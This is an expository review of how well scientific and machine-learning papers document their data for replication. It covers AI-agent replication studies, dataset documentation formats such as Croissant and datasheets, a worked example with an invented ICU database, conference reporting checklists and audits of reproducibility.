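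A paper in the *Economic Journal* did not explain how its data coded political parties. Claude Opus 4.6 assumed that 100 meant Democrats and got a C for the table, while GPT-5.4 correctly assumed 200 and got a B. In another paper, the agents had to guess which of several survey codes meant support for the Democrats, and the wrong guess lowered the grade by two levels. One line in a codebook would have settled either question, as would the original script, since it had to identify the Democrats.

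The agents apparently worked without the README files that came with the data, so a human team might have found some of these codings there. But a good guess can also hide poor documentation. Both agents faced the same gap and only one made a visible error, so studies that count failures will miss gaps that the replicators happened to fill correctly.

### Twelve sizes for one group of stars

A test from astronomy shows how much a few unsettled data choices can change a result. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to repeat a 2022 study by Rix and colleagues of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The 2022 study reported that these stars spread out over about 2.7 kiloparsecs (about 8,800 light-years).

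Every run confirmed that the stars cluster towards the centre, but the numbers were harder to match. The selection stated in the paper gave nearly 30,000 stars, while the original analysis had used 18,000 to 20,000. The difference could come from an unstated quality filter, the removal of duplicates or a newer release of the data.

Wang and colleagues then listed the choices that the paper seemed to leave open. There were three reasonable ways to select the stars. The analysis could also include or leave out the region near the plane of the galaxy, and correct or ignore a small known error in parallax, the apparent shift in a star's position from which astronomers calculate its distance. Together, these choices allowed 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses. All 12 ran without trouble and gave sizes from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, but only one gave a size of about 2.70.

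The parallax correction is only 0.02 milliarcseconds, but it matters a great deal for distant stars. In the simplest calculation, a star's distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by its parallax in milliarcseconds. A star with a measured parallax of 0.125 milliarcseconds is then 8 kiloparsecs away. Adding the correction raises the parallax to 0.145 and reduces the distance to 6.9 kiloparsecs.

All three choices concern the selection or preprocessing of data, so the case supports the view that data documentation can decide the outcome of a replication. It is a less clear example of missing documentation, because Rix and colleagues gave the correction in their paper. However, they didn't state at the later calculation that the correction applied there. The agents had read the correction but didn't realise that the calculation needed it until they saw its effect across the 12 analyses.

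The matching analysis isn't necessarily the original one either. The twelve results range from 2.16 to 3.53 and are about 0.12 apart on average, so one of them would probably be near 2.7 whatever Rix and colleagues had done. Wang and colleagues make a similar point and add that they fixed the list of analyses before running any and did not use the published figure to choose among them.

They also examined 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* and found that 11 left open at least one choice that a replicator would have to make. Some of these were choices of method and interpretation, so the figure does not measure poor data documentation alone. Their own manuscript also leaves choices open, since it has blanks, marked for completion at submission, for the names of the language models and the number of runs.

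### When the code runs and the numbers differ

Sharing code and data is enough only if reruns of studies that shared both nearly always succeed. Lin and colleagues tested their system on 40 such papers. Ten were AI-written, ten came from the machine-learning conference ICML, and the other 20 came from *Nature Communications* and *Nature Human Behaviour*. The system listed about 580 results to rerun.

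Replication attempts stopped before running a command for 47% of the listed results. Among the results that ran, 38.5% matched the paper, 27% gave a partial match or some other warning, and 34.5% ended in an error, which could be a crash or a clearly different number. Overall, only about a fifth of the listed results ran and matched the paper.

Code appears to have been a bigger obstacle than data for the reruns that never started. Missing code or model weights stopped a third of them, more than any other single cause. In the *Nature Human Behaviour* papers, incomplete code accounted for 65% of the blocked reruns, typically because the researchers had deposited their data without the analysis scripts. Restricted data was mainly a problem in the AI-written papers. In the *Nature Communications* papers, nearly half of the blocked results depended on laboratory work, which a computer cannot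 repeat however well it is documented.

At ICML the trouble came later. The system ran 132 of 167 planned reruns, but only 19 matched. Lin and colleagues do not divide the other 113 into data problems and other causes. They do report how success varied with the type of work, across all 40 papers:

| What the system reran | Matched | Ended in error |
|---|---|---|
| A statistical analysis of existing data | 48.9% | 21.4% |
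| A model that the authors had already trained | 39.0% | 38.2% |
| The training itself | 11.3% | 58.5% |

Training depends on the data and its split, but also on software versions, hardware, computing time and chance. The statistical analyses replicated best, although they should also have suffered badly if poor data descriptions were the main cause of mismatches. This suggests that many mismatches had other causes, but the evidence is weak because an analysis usually involves fewer steps that can go wrong.

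Some mismatches may come from neither the data nor the code. A *Nature Communications* paper on microscopy reported that a change in training had raised recall, the share of real events that a model finds, by "almost a factor of 2". Lin and colleagues recalculated the improvement from the paper's own data as a factor of 1.14 and concluded that the text had exaggerated it. Their correction may also be wrong, because the recalls they give, 0.43 and 0.49 (a ratio of 1.14), both come from models that used the new training. They may have compared the improved models with each other instead of with the old ones.

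Even before AI agents, open code did not always give the published result. Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers that had shared code and data, and succeeded with two (25%), according to Gundersen and colleagues. The rate was 86% in the 22-study replication, but both samples are tiny, and Gundersen and colleagues also wrote missing parts of the code themselves and accepted partial success.

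Readers cannot tell from the success rate alone whether failures came from the data or the code, but the remedy Arvan and colleagues proposed would help with both. They wanted conferences to require self-contained packages and evaluate them at publication, and they suggested that authors include an explicit script for each result. To produce the published number, the script has to use the right file, rows and split, so readers can check these details in the same place as the code.

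## Which data records let another team repeat the work?

A script can show which file and rows a team used, but a reader still needs to know where the file came from, what its columns mean and whether anyone has changed it since. Researchers have proposed several standard formats for recording this information. Most describe a dataset for all its potential users and don't record what a particular team did with it.

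### Datasheets, data statements and data cards

Electronic components come with datasheets that list their operating limits and test results. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for data. Fabris and colleagues count over fifty questions in the template, covering why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and who maintains it. Some of the answers would directly help a team repeating an experiment, such as whether the dataset has a recommended split, a list of known errors or a plan to keep old versions. But the main aims are to make creators reflect on their choices and to help users pick suitable data. Gebru and colleagues call reproducibility a secondary objective and did not design datasheets to track versions or to prove what a dataset contains.

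Data statements began with language data. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) were concerned that developers train systems on one population's language and use them on another's, so the format covers who the speakers and annotators were and which varieties of a language they used. The current version, which has 17 elements, is more useful for replication. *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (2024), by McMillan-Major and Bender, recommends listing the preprocessing steps in order, with the exact filters and tool versions, and writing a new statement for each version of the dataset. Creators should also say when they don't know something. SCI2S gives "No" under missing values for the Pima diabetes data, where "unknown" would have done less harm.

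Data cards were developed at Google. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes 22 cards written with 12 teams at a large technology company and the 31-topic template that resulted. The intended readers include reviewers and policy staff who may never open the data, so a card gives short summaries with links to more detail. This format is good for deciding whether to use a dataset, but it is less useful to a team repeating an experiment, because that team already knows which dataset it will use.

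### What a Croissant file contains

People write these three documents for other people. Croissant, which Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024) presented in *Croissant*, is a format that software can read. A Croissant file is a structured text file that accompanies the data, and a program can use it to find, download and load the dataset. The current version is 1.1, which the industry association MLCommons published on 29 January 2026. According to MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), the parts that matter most to a replicator are these:

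| To identify | A Croissant file has | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A "FileObject" for each single file, with its address and format, and a "FileSet" for a group of similar files, such as all the images in an archive | Required |
| Version | A number such as 2.1.0 | Recommended |
| Exact contents | A checksum for each file | Strongly recommended if the dataset has versions |
| Columns | A "RecordSet" for each table and a "Field" for each column, with its type and source | Available |
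| Coded values | A list that matches each code to its meaning | Partly experimental |
| Splits | A list of the parts and a field that assigns each record to one | Experimental |
| Row counts and averages | Notes attached to a table or column | Available |

A checksum is a short string that a program computes from every byte of a file. If one byte changes, the checksum almost certainly changes too, so two teams can compare their copies without sending each other the data. Croissant uses a type called SHA-256, which is 64 digits long.

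A file can satisfy the specification without a version number, a checksum or a split. Even a completed field can be wrong, as it is in some of the specification's own examples. The first example gives 32-digit strings as SHA-256 checksums. Elsewhere, the examples list the same archive of translated sentences twice, at the same address, with two different checksums, only one of which has the right length. Such errors do little harm in an example, but in a real record they would lead a replicator with the correct file to conclude that somebody had changed it.

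Splits can be recorded quite precisely. In the example for COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, a program reads "train", "val" or "test" from the name of the archive that holds each picture. Records of provenance, the main addition in version 1.1, can be much vaguer. One example, for a dataset made by deliberately damaging the images in ImageNet, lists ImageNet as the source and "Corruption Transformation" as the process, which is not enough information to repeat the damage.

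Version numbers are also less informative for datasets that grow continuously. MLCommons advises publishers not to change the version when they only add recent data, and to leave out checksums for files they expect to update. A paper that uses such a dataset has to give the dates its data covers as well as the version.

Dataset repositories adopted Croissant quickly. Three large ones, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML, have supported it since version 1.0, according to Google Research's *Croissant*. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets now have Croissant files. However, a repository can generate these files from whatever documentation it already has, so the total doesn't show how many contain a codebook, a checksum or a split. The format also doesn't correct mistakes. If somebody entered the old German Credit codes, every program that read the file would load the same reversed meanings.

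### Describing a dataset and describing an experiment

A good dataset record is not enough to let another team repeat the work. Johnson and colleagues tried to rebuild the hospital cohorts from 28 studies, all of which used versions of one well-known database. Even from a perfect datasheet for that database, a reader could not have learned which patients any of the studies had selected.

| Fact | The dataset's record can give | The experiment's record has to add |
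|---|---|---|
| Source and version | All versions, with checksums | The one this team used |
| Records | The size of the whole dataset | Each filter in order, and the count after it |
| Meaning of columns | The codebook | The columns the model received, and any recoding |
| Preprocessing | What the creators did before release | What the team did after downloading |
| Split | A recommended split, if there is one | The split the team used, record by record |
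| Score | Usually nothing | The measure, the test records and the number of runs |

A team can close this gap by publishing its selected and processed data as a new dataset, because the documentation of that dataset then has to cover the filters. Many hospital researchers aren't allowed to do this, but they can still supply five things, each of which helps detect a different kind of error.

A permanent identifier, such as a DOI, keeps working when a website moves, but the files it leads to may have changed, so it needs a checksum beside it. A file that lists the records in each part of the split is safer than the random seed that Achterweust and colleagues recommend reporting. With the extraction and preprocessing code, another team can check details that the text leaves unclear. Row counts after every filter show where two selections diverge, and expected summary statistics show where the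 column values differ.

### A complete record for an invented study

Suppose a team uses an invented database, Northfield ICU, to predict which patients will die in hospital. The model receives data from their first 24 hours in intensive care. The team's record could look like this, with each checksum cut to its first eight digits:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | Northfield ICU, version 2.1.0, with its DOI; file stays.csv, 24,310 rows, SHA-256 7c1e90b4… |
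| Label | died_in_hospital: 1 = died before leaving hospital, 0 = left alive |
| Features | Age, and the first heart rate, creatinine and lactate values within 24 hours of entering the ICU |
| Code | select.py for the filters and prepare.py for the rest, both release 1.0 |
| Split | Random by patient: 9,800 training, 2,100 validation and 2,100 test stays; splits.csv lists every stay number and its part, SHA-256 e25a118d… |
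| Missing values | Filled with the median of the training part |
| Expected values in the training part | Mean age 63.4; lactate missing for 41% of stays and filled with 1.7 mmol/L |
| Score | AUROC of 0.81 for one run of logistic regression on the 2,100 test stays, which include 208 deaths |

The filters have their own table:

| Step | Stays left | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ICU stays | 24,310 | 2,790 | 11.5% |
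| 1. Patient is 18 or older on entering the ICU | 22,640 | 2,716 | 12.0% |
| 2. First ICU stay of each patient | 18,105 | 1,991 | 11.0% |
| 3. At least 24 hours in the ICU | 14,420 | 1,442 | 10.0% |
| 4. At least one heart rate in those 24 hours | 14,000 | 1,386 | 9.9% |

The steps have to stay in this order. If a patient's first stay lasted six hours and the second lasted three days, step 2 keeps only the first stay and step 3 then removes it, which excludes the patient. A team that applied step 3 first would keep the second stay. Because step 2 leaves one stay per patient, no patient can appear in both the training and test sets.

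### How a replicator would find a mismatch

A second team with access to the database writes its own selection program and gets 14,790 stays, not 14,000. The checksum of stays.csv matches, so both teams started from the same file. The counts also match after steps 1 and 2, but after step 3 the second team has 15,233 stays where the record has 14,420, so the error must be in the 24-hour rule. The second team had measured the time from hospital admission, which is often earlier than ICU entry. With the ICU times, it gets 14,420 stays and 1,442 deaths.

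This search takes much longer without the intermediate counts. If each of the four rules has three plausible readings, a team that knows only the final count may have to try 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 combinations. With a count after each step, it can settle one rule at a time, in at most 3 × 4 = 12 attempts.

The second team now has 14,000 stays and 1,386 deaths, as published, but a comparison with the stay numbers in splits.csv shows that 25 stays are different. All 25 belong to patients who moved between two units on the day they arrived. The database gives both stays the same starting date, and the two programs kept different ones. Counts could not have revealed this, because each program kept one stay per patient and the number of deaths was the same.

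After correcting this, the second team finds that its program fills missing lactate values with 1.8 instead of 1.7, because it computed the median from all 14,000 stays rather than just the 9,800 in the training set. If the score still differs once everything in the record matches, the most likely causes are the model, the software, chance or a step that the first team forgot to write down.

### Two AI agents and eight neuroscience datasets

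Using somebody else's data correctly is hard, even with the paper and code. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) gave two AI agents the data, code and paper from each of eight studies of brain activity in mice. The agents, Claude Code running on Opus 4.6 and Codex running on GPT-5.4, had to convert each dataset to a common format and use it to train a simple model that predicts from brain activity what the animal was doing. Each agent tried each dataset three times.

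All 48 runs produced a working dataset and a trained model, but only 11 (23%) passed every automatic comparison with a reference solution the researchers had written by hand. Some failures were harmless, such as when Codex gave times in seconds where the reference used minutes. But a bad conversion could still score well. In one run, Claude Code cut each trial into about 12 time steps where the reference had 265, which removed much of the activity the data was meant to capture, yet the model's predictions improved.

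Two people graded 1,236 decisions. The first judged 159 of them (13%) wrong or doubtful. If an agent got each decision right 87% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would finish a run of roughly 26 decisions without a mistake only about 3% of the time. But the grades are partly a matter of opinion. The two people agreed on 90% of the decisions, but mostly on ones they both accepted. Of the 218 decisions that at least one of them objected to, both objected to only 95.

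The agents excluded the wrong trials or brain cells, used the wrong time resolution, or computed a variable by the wrong procedure. They also assumed things about the data without checking, sometimes because a column had a misleading name. Few of the mistakes were crashes or other plain programming errors, and most concerned facts that an experiment's record should contain. The same agent often made different choices on different attempts, so one successful run is weak evidence that a dataset is clearly documented.

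Zhang and Branson advise data publishers to supply four things:

- working code that loads, processes and analyses the data, which they consider most important;
- clear variable names, or short explanations beside them;
- the processed variables that most users will want, so that nobody has to recompute them from raw recordings;
- expected statistics and other targets that an agent can check its work against.

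They did not test this advice by adding these materials to a dataset and repeating the task. An experiment in which other agents looked for the mistakes gives some indirect support for the last point. Without a reference solution, Claude caught 45 of the 159 mistakes and Codex caught 89. With the reference solution and its explanations, they caught 114 and 137, but also raised more false alarms. A full reference solution contains far more information than a table of expected statistics, so a table would presumably help less.

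Newer models did better. With improved instructions, Opus 5 averaged 91% when agents graded its work against the reference solutions, but some of its conversions still contained errors.

### Has anyone tested whether a format helps?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a datasheet, a data statement, a data card or a Croissant file makes replication more likely to succeed. In *From Guidelines to Practice*, Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026) note that most research on documentation measures how well people report their work, not whether others can reproduce it.

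Their own study comes closest. In 47 sessions, people with basic programming skills each tried to run one method from computational social science, such as sorting texts by topic. Eighteen worked from ordinary public repositories, 19 from repositories whose documentation the researchers had improved, and ten from improved repositories with all the software preinstalled. Better documentation substantially reduced repository-related errors, and the group with preinstalled software had the highest success rate and the shortest times.

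This is encouraging, but it concerns instructions for running code, not records of data. Success meant getting the method to run and understanding its output, not matching a published number. Momeni and colleagues also point out that the study was not a randomised trial with matched tasks. The groups worked with different repositories, which may explain some of the difference.

Zhang and Branson saw no clear sign that agents did better on mouse datasets that were in Neurodata Without Borders, a standard format for brain recordings, or that came with official software for reading them. This evidence is inconclusive because there were only eight mouse datasets, they varied in difficulty, and the agents often ignored the official software and read the raw files. But the result is plausible, because the standard provides a place for information about each trial and leaves researchers to name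 the columns. A program can open a column called "trial_outcome" even if its user doesn't know what counted as an outcome.

### Cost, privacy and outdated records

Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet will always take time to write. Many creators don't make the effort. In July 2022, only 1,925 of the 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face (28%) had a non-empty descriptive page, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023). Fabris and colleagues wrote full datasheets for the three most popular fairness datasets, but found that this would not scale to the rest, so they wrote short "data briefs" for those.

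McMillan-Major and Bender recommend drafting the documentation before collecting any data, since it takes longer to write once people have forgotten their reasons. Automation can also save time, and Croissant comes with a free software library that creates and checks its files. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because dataset creators would no longer have to think about their choices. For replication, it seems sensible to divide the work. A selection script can print row counts, medians and checksums every time it runs, with almost no extra effort, and people can spend their time explaining what a code means or why they excluded a group.

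Privacy is a weaker objection to publishing documentation than to sharing data. McMillan-Major and Bender advise publishing the documentation even when the data has to stay closed, and Croissant metadata can include who may use a medical dataset and for what. The Northfield filter table identifies nobody. A table for a rare disease might identify someone if one step removed a single patient, so a team may have to merge steps or withhold small counts. The team can keep a list of stay numbers with the database, where only approved users can see it. Replacing each number with its checksum would not make the list safe to publish, because anyone could compute the checksums of all possible numbers and compare them with the list.

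Records also go out of date. Dataset creators can fix this by updating the documentation with every release and telling users where to find reported errors. The templates for datasheets and data statements both cover this. But the record of a finished experiment should not change, because it describes what a team did with one version of the dataset. It remains useful for exact replication only while somebody keeps that version.

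Privacy and replication can conflict. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend that creators have a process for deleting people's data on request. If 12 patients withdraw from Northfield ICU, the hospital should delete their records from the old version too, and the published checksum will no longer match. The hospital can at least announce how many stays it removed. A replicator who then finds 13,991 stays instead of 14,000 will know that the missing nine could be withdrawals rather than an error in her selection program.

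## Have reporting rules improved data documentation?

Few researchers will write a record as full as Northfield ICU's unless asked. Since 2019, the leading AI conferences have asked for this kind of documentation, mostly through checklists that authors complete when they submit a paper. Papers began sharing more data and code before the checklists were introduced, and they now share far more than they did ten years ago. There is much less evidence that authors describe their data better.

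### What authors have to report

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced its checklist in 2019. AAAI and IJCAI followed in 2021 and ICML in 2023. Since 2022, ICLR has invited authors to add an optional statement. According to a comparison by Coakley and colleagues, all five ask about open data, but only NeurIPS, IJCAI and ICML ask about the data split.

Language-processing conferences have asked for more. NAACL's 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* covers the number of examples, the distribution of labels, the split, any excluded data and all preprocessing steps. A replicator who had all this information would have little left to guess. ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system in the same field, uses the *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which draws largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and two others.

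NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they leave out the checklist, but much of what the checklist covers is optional. For ordinary papers, NeurIPS (2026) only encourages authors to submit code and data. It also encourages those with a new dataset to put it in a lasting repository, with a permanent identifier and standard metadata, or explain why they can't.

Reviewers don't have to consult the checklist or read the supplementary material, where authors submit code and data. NeurIPS also reminds reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper. This leniency makes some sense, because authors who expected to be punished for a "no" would be tempted to write "yes".

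The rules are stricter in the conference's track for evaluations and datasets. Anyone who submits a new dataset there, even a synthetic one, must supply a Croissant file, the machine-readable description discussed earlier. The conference runs automated checks on the dataset after the deadline. It may remove a paper if the authors don't publish the data by the time the final version is due, or if they change the data so much that the reviews no longer apply (NeurIPS, 2026).

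Even when NeurIPS requires a Croissant file, authors can leave out the description of the columns if Croissant can't handle their type of file. A more important limit is that the requirement covers only new datasets. A team that selects 14,000 patients from an existing hospital database doesn't need a Croissant file, although a second team would struggle to repeat the selection. NeurIPS does tell such teams to share the code they used to modify the data, which would probably help a replicator more than a Croissant file would.

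### A language model reads 56,800 papers

Coakley and colleagues collected all 56,800 main-conference papers that the five conferences published from 2014 to 2024. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to classify each paper as empirical or not from its text and to answer yes or no on seven items: open datasets, the data split, open code, pseudocode, hardware, software versions and the experiment's settings. They required the model to quote the passage behind each answer. The results cover the 52,328 empirical papers.

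| Share of empirical papers that | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| use an open dataset | 68% | 91% |
| share code | 13% | 69% |
| do both | 11% | 64% |
| do neither | 29% | 4% |
| report at least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |
| report all seven | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The team had refined its questions on 400 papers that earlier researchers had graded by hand. To test the model's accuracy, it then graded 160 randomly chosen papers itself. The published error rates imply these counts:

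| Item | Papers with it, graded by hand | Papers with it, according to the model | Papers the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open dataset | 119 | 124 | 9 |
| Open code | 74 | 81 | 11 |
| Split | 55 | 53 | 20 |

These errors are too small to explain the rise in sharing, but they affect the exact figures. The model overcounted papers with code by about 9%. If it overcounted by as much in 2024, the true share was nearer 63% than 69%. For splits, its errors nearly cancelled out in the total, but they may not in every year.

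The hand grading also found that about three quarters of the 160 papers used an open dataset, but only about a third described their data split. A few are theoretical papers with no data to split, but leaving them out would not change these proportions much.

Coakley and colleagues show the yearly rates for splits only in a graph, but they give the slopes. Across all five conferences, the share of papers describing the split rose by 2.2 percentage points a year from 2014 to 2018 and by 0.4 points a year from 2019 to 2024. Growth in code sharing sped up over the same periods, from 4.2 to 5.8 points a year.

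A paper could also get a "yes" easily. It met the open-data criterion if it used a well-known dataset such as MNIST, and one open dataset was enough even if the others were private. For code, the model checked for a link or a statement that the authors had released it, but did not test whether links worked. An "80/10/10 split" counted as a description, although it doesn't specify which records went into each part. However, the model had no access to code repositories or separate supplements, so it must have missed some splits described there.

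### Did the checklists make a difference?

Coakley and colleagues fitted one trend line to the years before each conference introduced its checklist and another to the years after. They did this for seven items at five conferences, which gave 35 comparisons. In 15 of them, the trend was steeper after the checklist was introduced.

If checklists had no effect and each comparison were like a coin toss, 15 or more trends would be steeper 84% of the time (p = 0.84). The p-value would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 only with at least 23 steeper trends. The two data items had steeper trends in only three of ten comparisons, a smaller share than the other items. The table gives their slopes in percentage points a year.

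| Conference | Introduced | Asks about splits | Splits, before | Splits, after | Open datasets, before | Open datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2019 | yes | 0.28 | 2.10 | 2.77 | 1.60 |
| AAAI | 2021 | no | 5.09 | −3.15 | 4.66 | 1.11 |
| IJCAI | 2021 | yes | 3.91 | −2.24 | 3.61 | 0.53 |
| ICLR (optional statement) | 2022 | no | 0.01 | −3.27 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| ICML | 2023 | yes | −0.15 | −0.61 | 1.35 | 1.62 |

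The test provides no evidence that checklists sped up the improvement, but they could still have helped, because a checklist may raise the level of documentation without changing the slope. Suppose the share of a conference's papers that describe their data split grows by two points a year, from 40% in 2016 to 44% in 2018. In 2019 a checklist adds ten points on top of the usual two, bringing the share to 56%, and in 2020 it reaches 58%. The slope is two points a year both before and after the jump, so the test does not detect the ten-point gain.

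Some trends also had little room to become steeper. By 2024, 91% of papers used open data, and a share that high can't keep growing by four or five points a year. For ICML, the "after" period covers only 2023 and 2024, so its slope is the difference between two yearly values.

The count of 15 also gives small and large changes equal weight. It includes ICLR's trend for open datasets, which went from slightly falling to flat, and NeurIPS's trend for hardware, which jumped from 0.8 to 11.7 points a year. The NeurIPS jump is the best sign in the data that a checklist can change what authors write. But reporting of hardware sped up at all five conferences, including ICLR, whose statement doesn't cover hardware.

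If checklists work, they should mainly affect the items they mention. The team listed what each conference asks about, and the trend became steeper in 12 of the 26 comparisons where the item was listed for that conference (46%) and in three of the nine where it was not (33%). This difference is in the expected direction but is far too small to rule out chance.

The before-and-after comparison also has no control group, because every similar conference eventually introduced some guidance. Many researchers submit to several of the five conferences, so the 2019 NeurIPS checklist may have changed ICML papers years before ICML had its own. Coakley and colleagues add that they could not control for the possibility that authors choose a conference partly for its rules.

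The checklist can distort the measurement. The model marked one 2022 NeurIPS paper as having shared its code because the authors had answered "Yes" to the checklist's question about code, and the checklist was part of the paper's text. The human grader disagreed. Errors like this make a checklist look more effective than it is, so they can't explain why the test found no effect.

An experiment would give a clearer answer, and NeurIPS already runs randomised trials of its reviewing process. The organisers could, for example, pick half of the submissions at random, have somebody check their data descriptions against the checklist, and compare the final versions of those papers with the rest.

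### The estimate that 64% of papers are reproducible

Coakley and colleagues also estimate how many of the papers another team could reproduce. They take the success rates from the 22 replication attempts described earlier, 86% for studies that shared code and data and 33% for those that shared only data. In 2024, 64% of empirical papers had both, and another 27% had open data but no code. The estimate is therefore

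0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64.

That the result equals the share of papers with code and data is a coincidence. For 2014, the same calculation gives 28%.

Nobody tried to replicate any of the 2024 papers for this estimate. It assumes that the two rates, which come from highly cited papers published in 2012, 2014 and 2016, hold for every conference in every year. Experiments on large language models can need far more computing than most of those older studies did, which would make replication harder. Better software tools and AI assistants would make it easier, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

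The rates are also imprecise. The estimate for 2024 is 35% if both rates are at the lower ends of their 95% confidence intervals (49% and 15%) and 78% if both are at the upper ends (97% and 58%).

Gundersen and colleagues also counted partial successes. If only full successes count, the rates are 5 of 7 and 1 of 15, and the estimate falls to

0.64 × 5/7 + 0.27 × 1/15 ≈ 0.48.

The remaining 9% of papers used private data. Coakley and colleagues say they exclude these papers because nobody has measured a success rate for them, but the sum counts them as failures. Excluding them means dividing the sum by the other 91%, which raises the original estimate to 70%.

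The main problem for data documentation is that the calculation doesn't include its quality. The two rates are fixed, so the whole rise from 28% to 64% comes from changes in how many papers share code and data. The 2024 estimate would be 64% whether every author had published a full codebook and a list of test records or had given only the dataset's name. Coakley and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no items don't capture the quality of what authors share.

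### What closer audits found

In three other audits, people read papers and their supporting material more closely. The most detailed on data is *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou et al., 2025). It examined 249 competitions, comprising 458 tasks, held between 2018 and 2023, in which teams competed to analyse the same medical images. Researchers often reuse the datasets from these competitions for years afterwards. Thirty observers graded whether the organisers had described each aspect of the data sufficiently, partly or not at all.

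The datasets were public for 81% of tasks, often with restrictions, but the organisers sufficiently described how the data were split in only 19%. They did not report how they had selected cases in 49% of tasks, and gave no eligibility criteria in 50%. They fully documented the instructions for labelling the images in only 40%. A second team trying to collect a comparable dataset would have to guess at most of these details.

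The audit's results also depend heavily on the grading scale. Organisers described patients' ages in enough detail for 5% of tasks and gave partial information, such as the average age, for 26%. A yes-or-no question that accepted any mention of age would have raised the 5% figure at least fivefold.

Formal approval did not guarantee compliance either. Only 40% of the peer-reviewed competitions released their data under the licence that the conference chairs had approved. The licence has little direct effect on replication, but it is easy to check, and organisers who do not follow the approved licence may well not follow the approved data description.

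Destefanis and colleagues scored each of the 101 papers in their audit of software defect prediction on 27 yes-or-no questions, including whether a reader could identify, obtain and reuse the data, the processing tools and the results. Two people read each paper. The median score was 14 out of 27. Journal papers scored somewhat higher than conference papers, perhaps because they have more space.

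The audit also counted nine kinds of problem, including missing links to data or code. The typical paper had four, and this number did not fall between 2019 and 2023. This is only weak evidence that data documentation did not improve, because the period is short and several of the nine problems concern statistics and experimental design.

The third audit is more encouraging about data. In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) checked 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 on using language models for programming and related work, along with their code repositories. Only 51 papers (8%) had a data problem, such as a dataset that was unavailable or poorly described. Version problems were more common, at 32%, but most of these must concern software or models, because the team also counted a dataset without a version as a data problem.

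This audit's result conflicts less with the other two than it appears to, because its criteria for a data problem do not include the data split or the selection of records. Many of the papers it covers also test models on standard sets of programming problems, which may require little selection. Still, only 13% of the papers had no problem of any kind.

Siddiq and colleagues also looked at a stricter kind of rule. Some software conferences award badges to papers after examiners inspect the shared material, and certain badges require the examiners to run it. Two of the 63 papers with a badge (3%) had a data problem, compared with 49 of the 577 without a badge (8%). But half of the 34 papers with badges in 2025 had a version problem, compared with 39% of that year's other papers, so examiners evidently don't check everything. The numbers are small, and authors who applied for a badge were probably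 more careful to begin with.

### Why the yes-or-no count looks better

The three audits cover different fields from the 56,800-paper study, and two of them stop in 2023, so some of the gap may be real. Papers at the top AI conferences may be better documented. But the different counting methods would produce a gap even for the same papers.

A yes-or-no count shows whether authors mention an item, but not whether a replicator can use it. For example, a grader who read only the papers would have marked all the dead links that Destefanis and colleagues found as a "yes".

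A replicator also needs several facts at once, and a separate percentage for each fact hides how rarely they occur together. Suppose a replicator needs six facts about the data, and each appears in 80% of papers. If the facts are independent of one another, the share of papers that report all six is

0.8<sup>6</sup> ≈ 26%.

In practice, careful authors tend to report many items and careless authors few, so the true share would be higher than 26%, but it could not exceed 80%. Similarly, in the 56,800-paper study, 91% of papers from 2024 used open data and 69% shared code, but only 1.7% reported all seven items.
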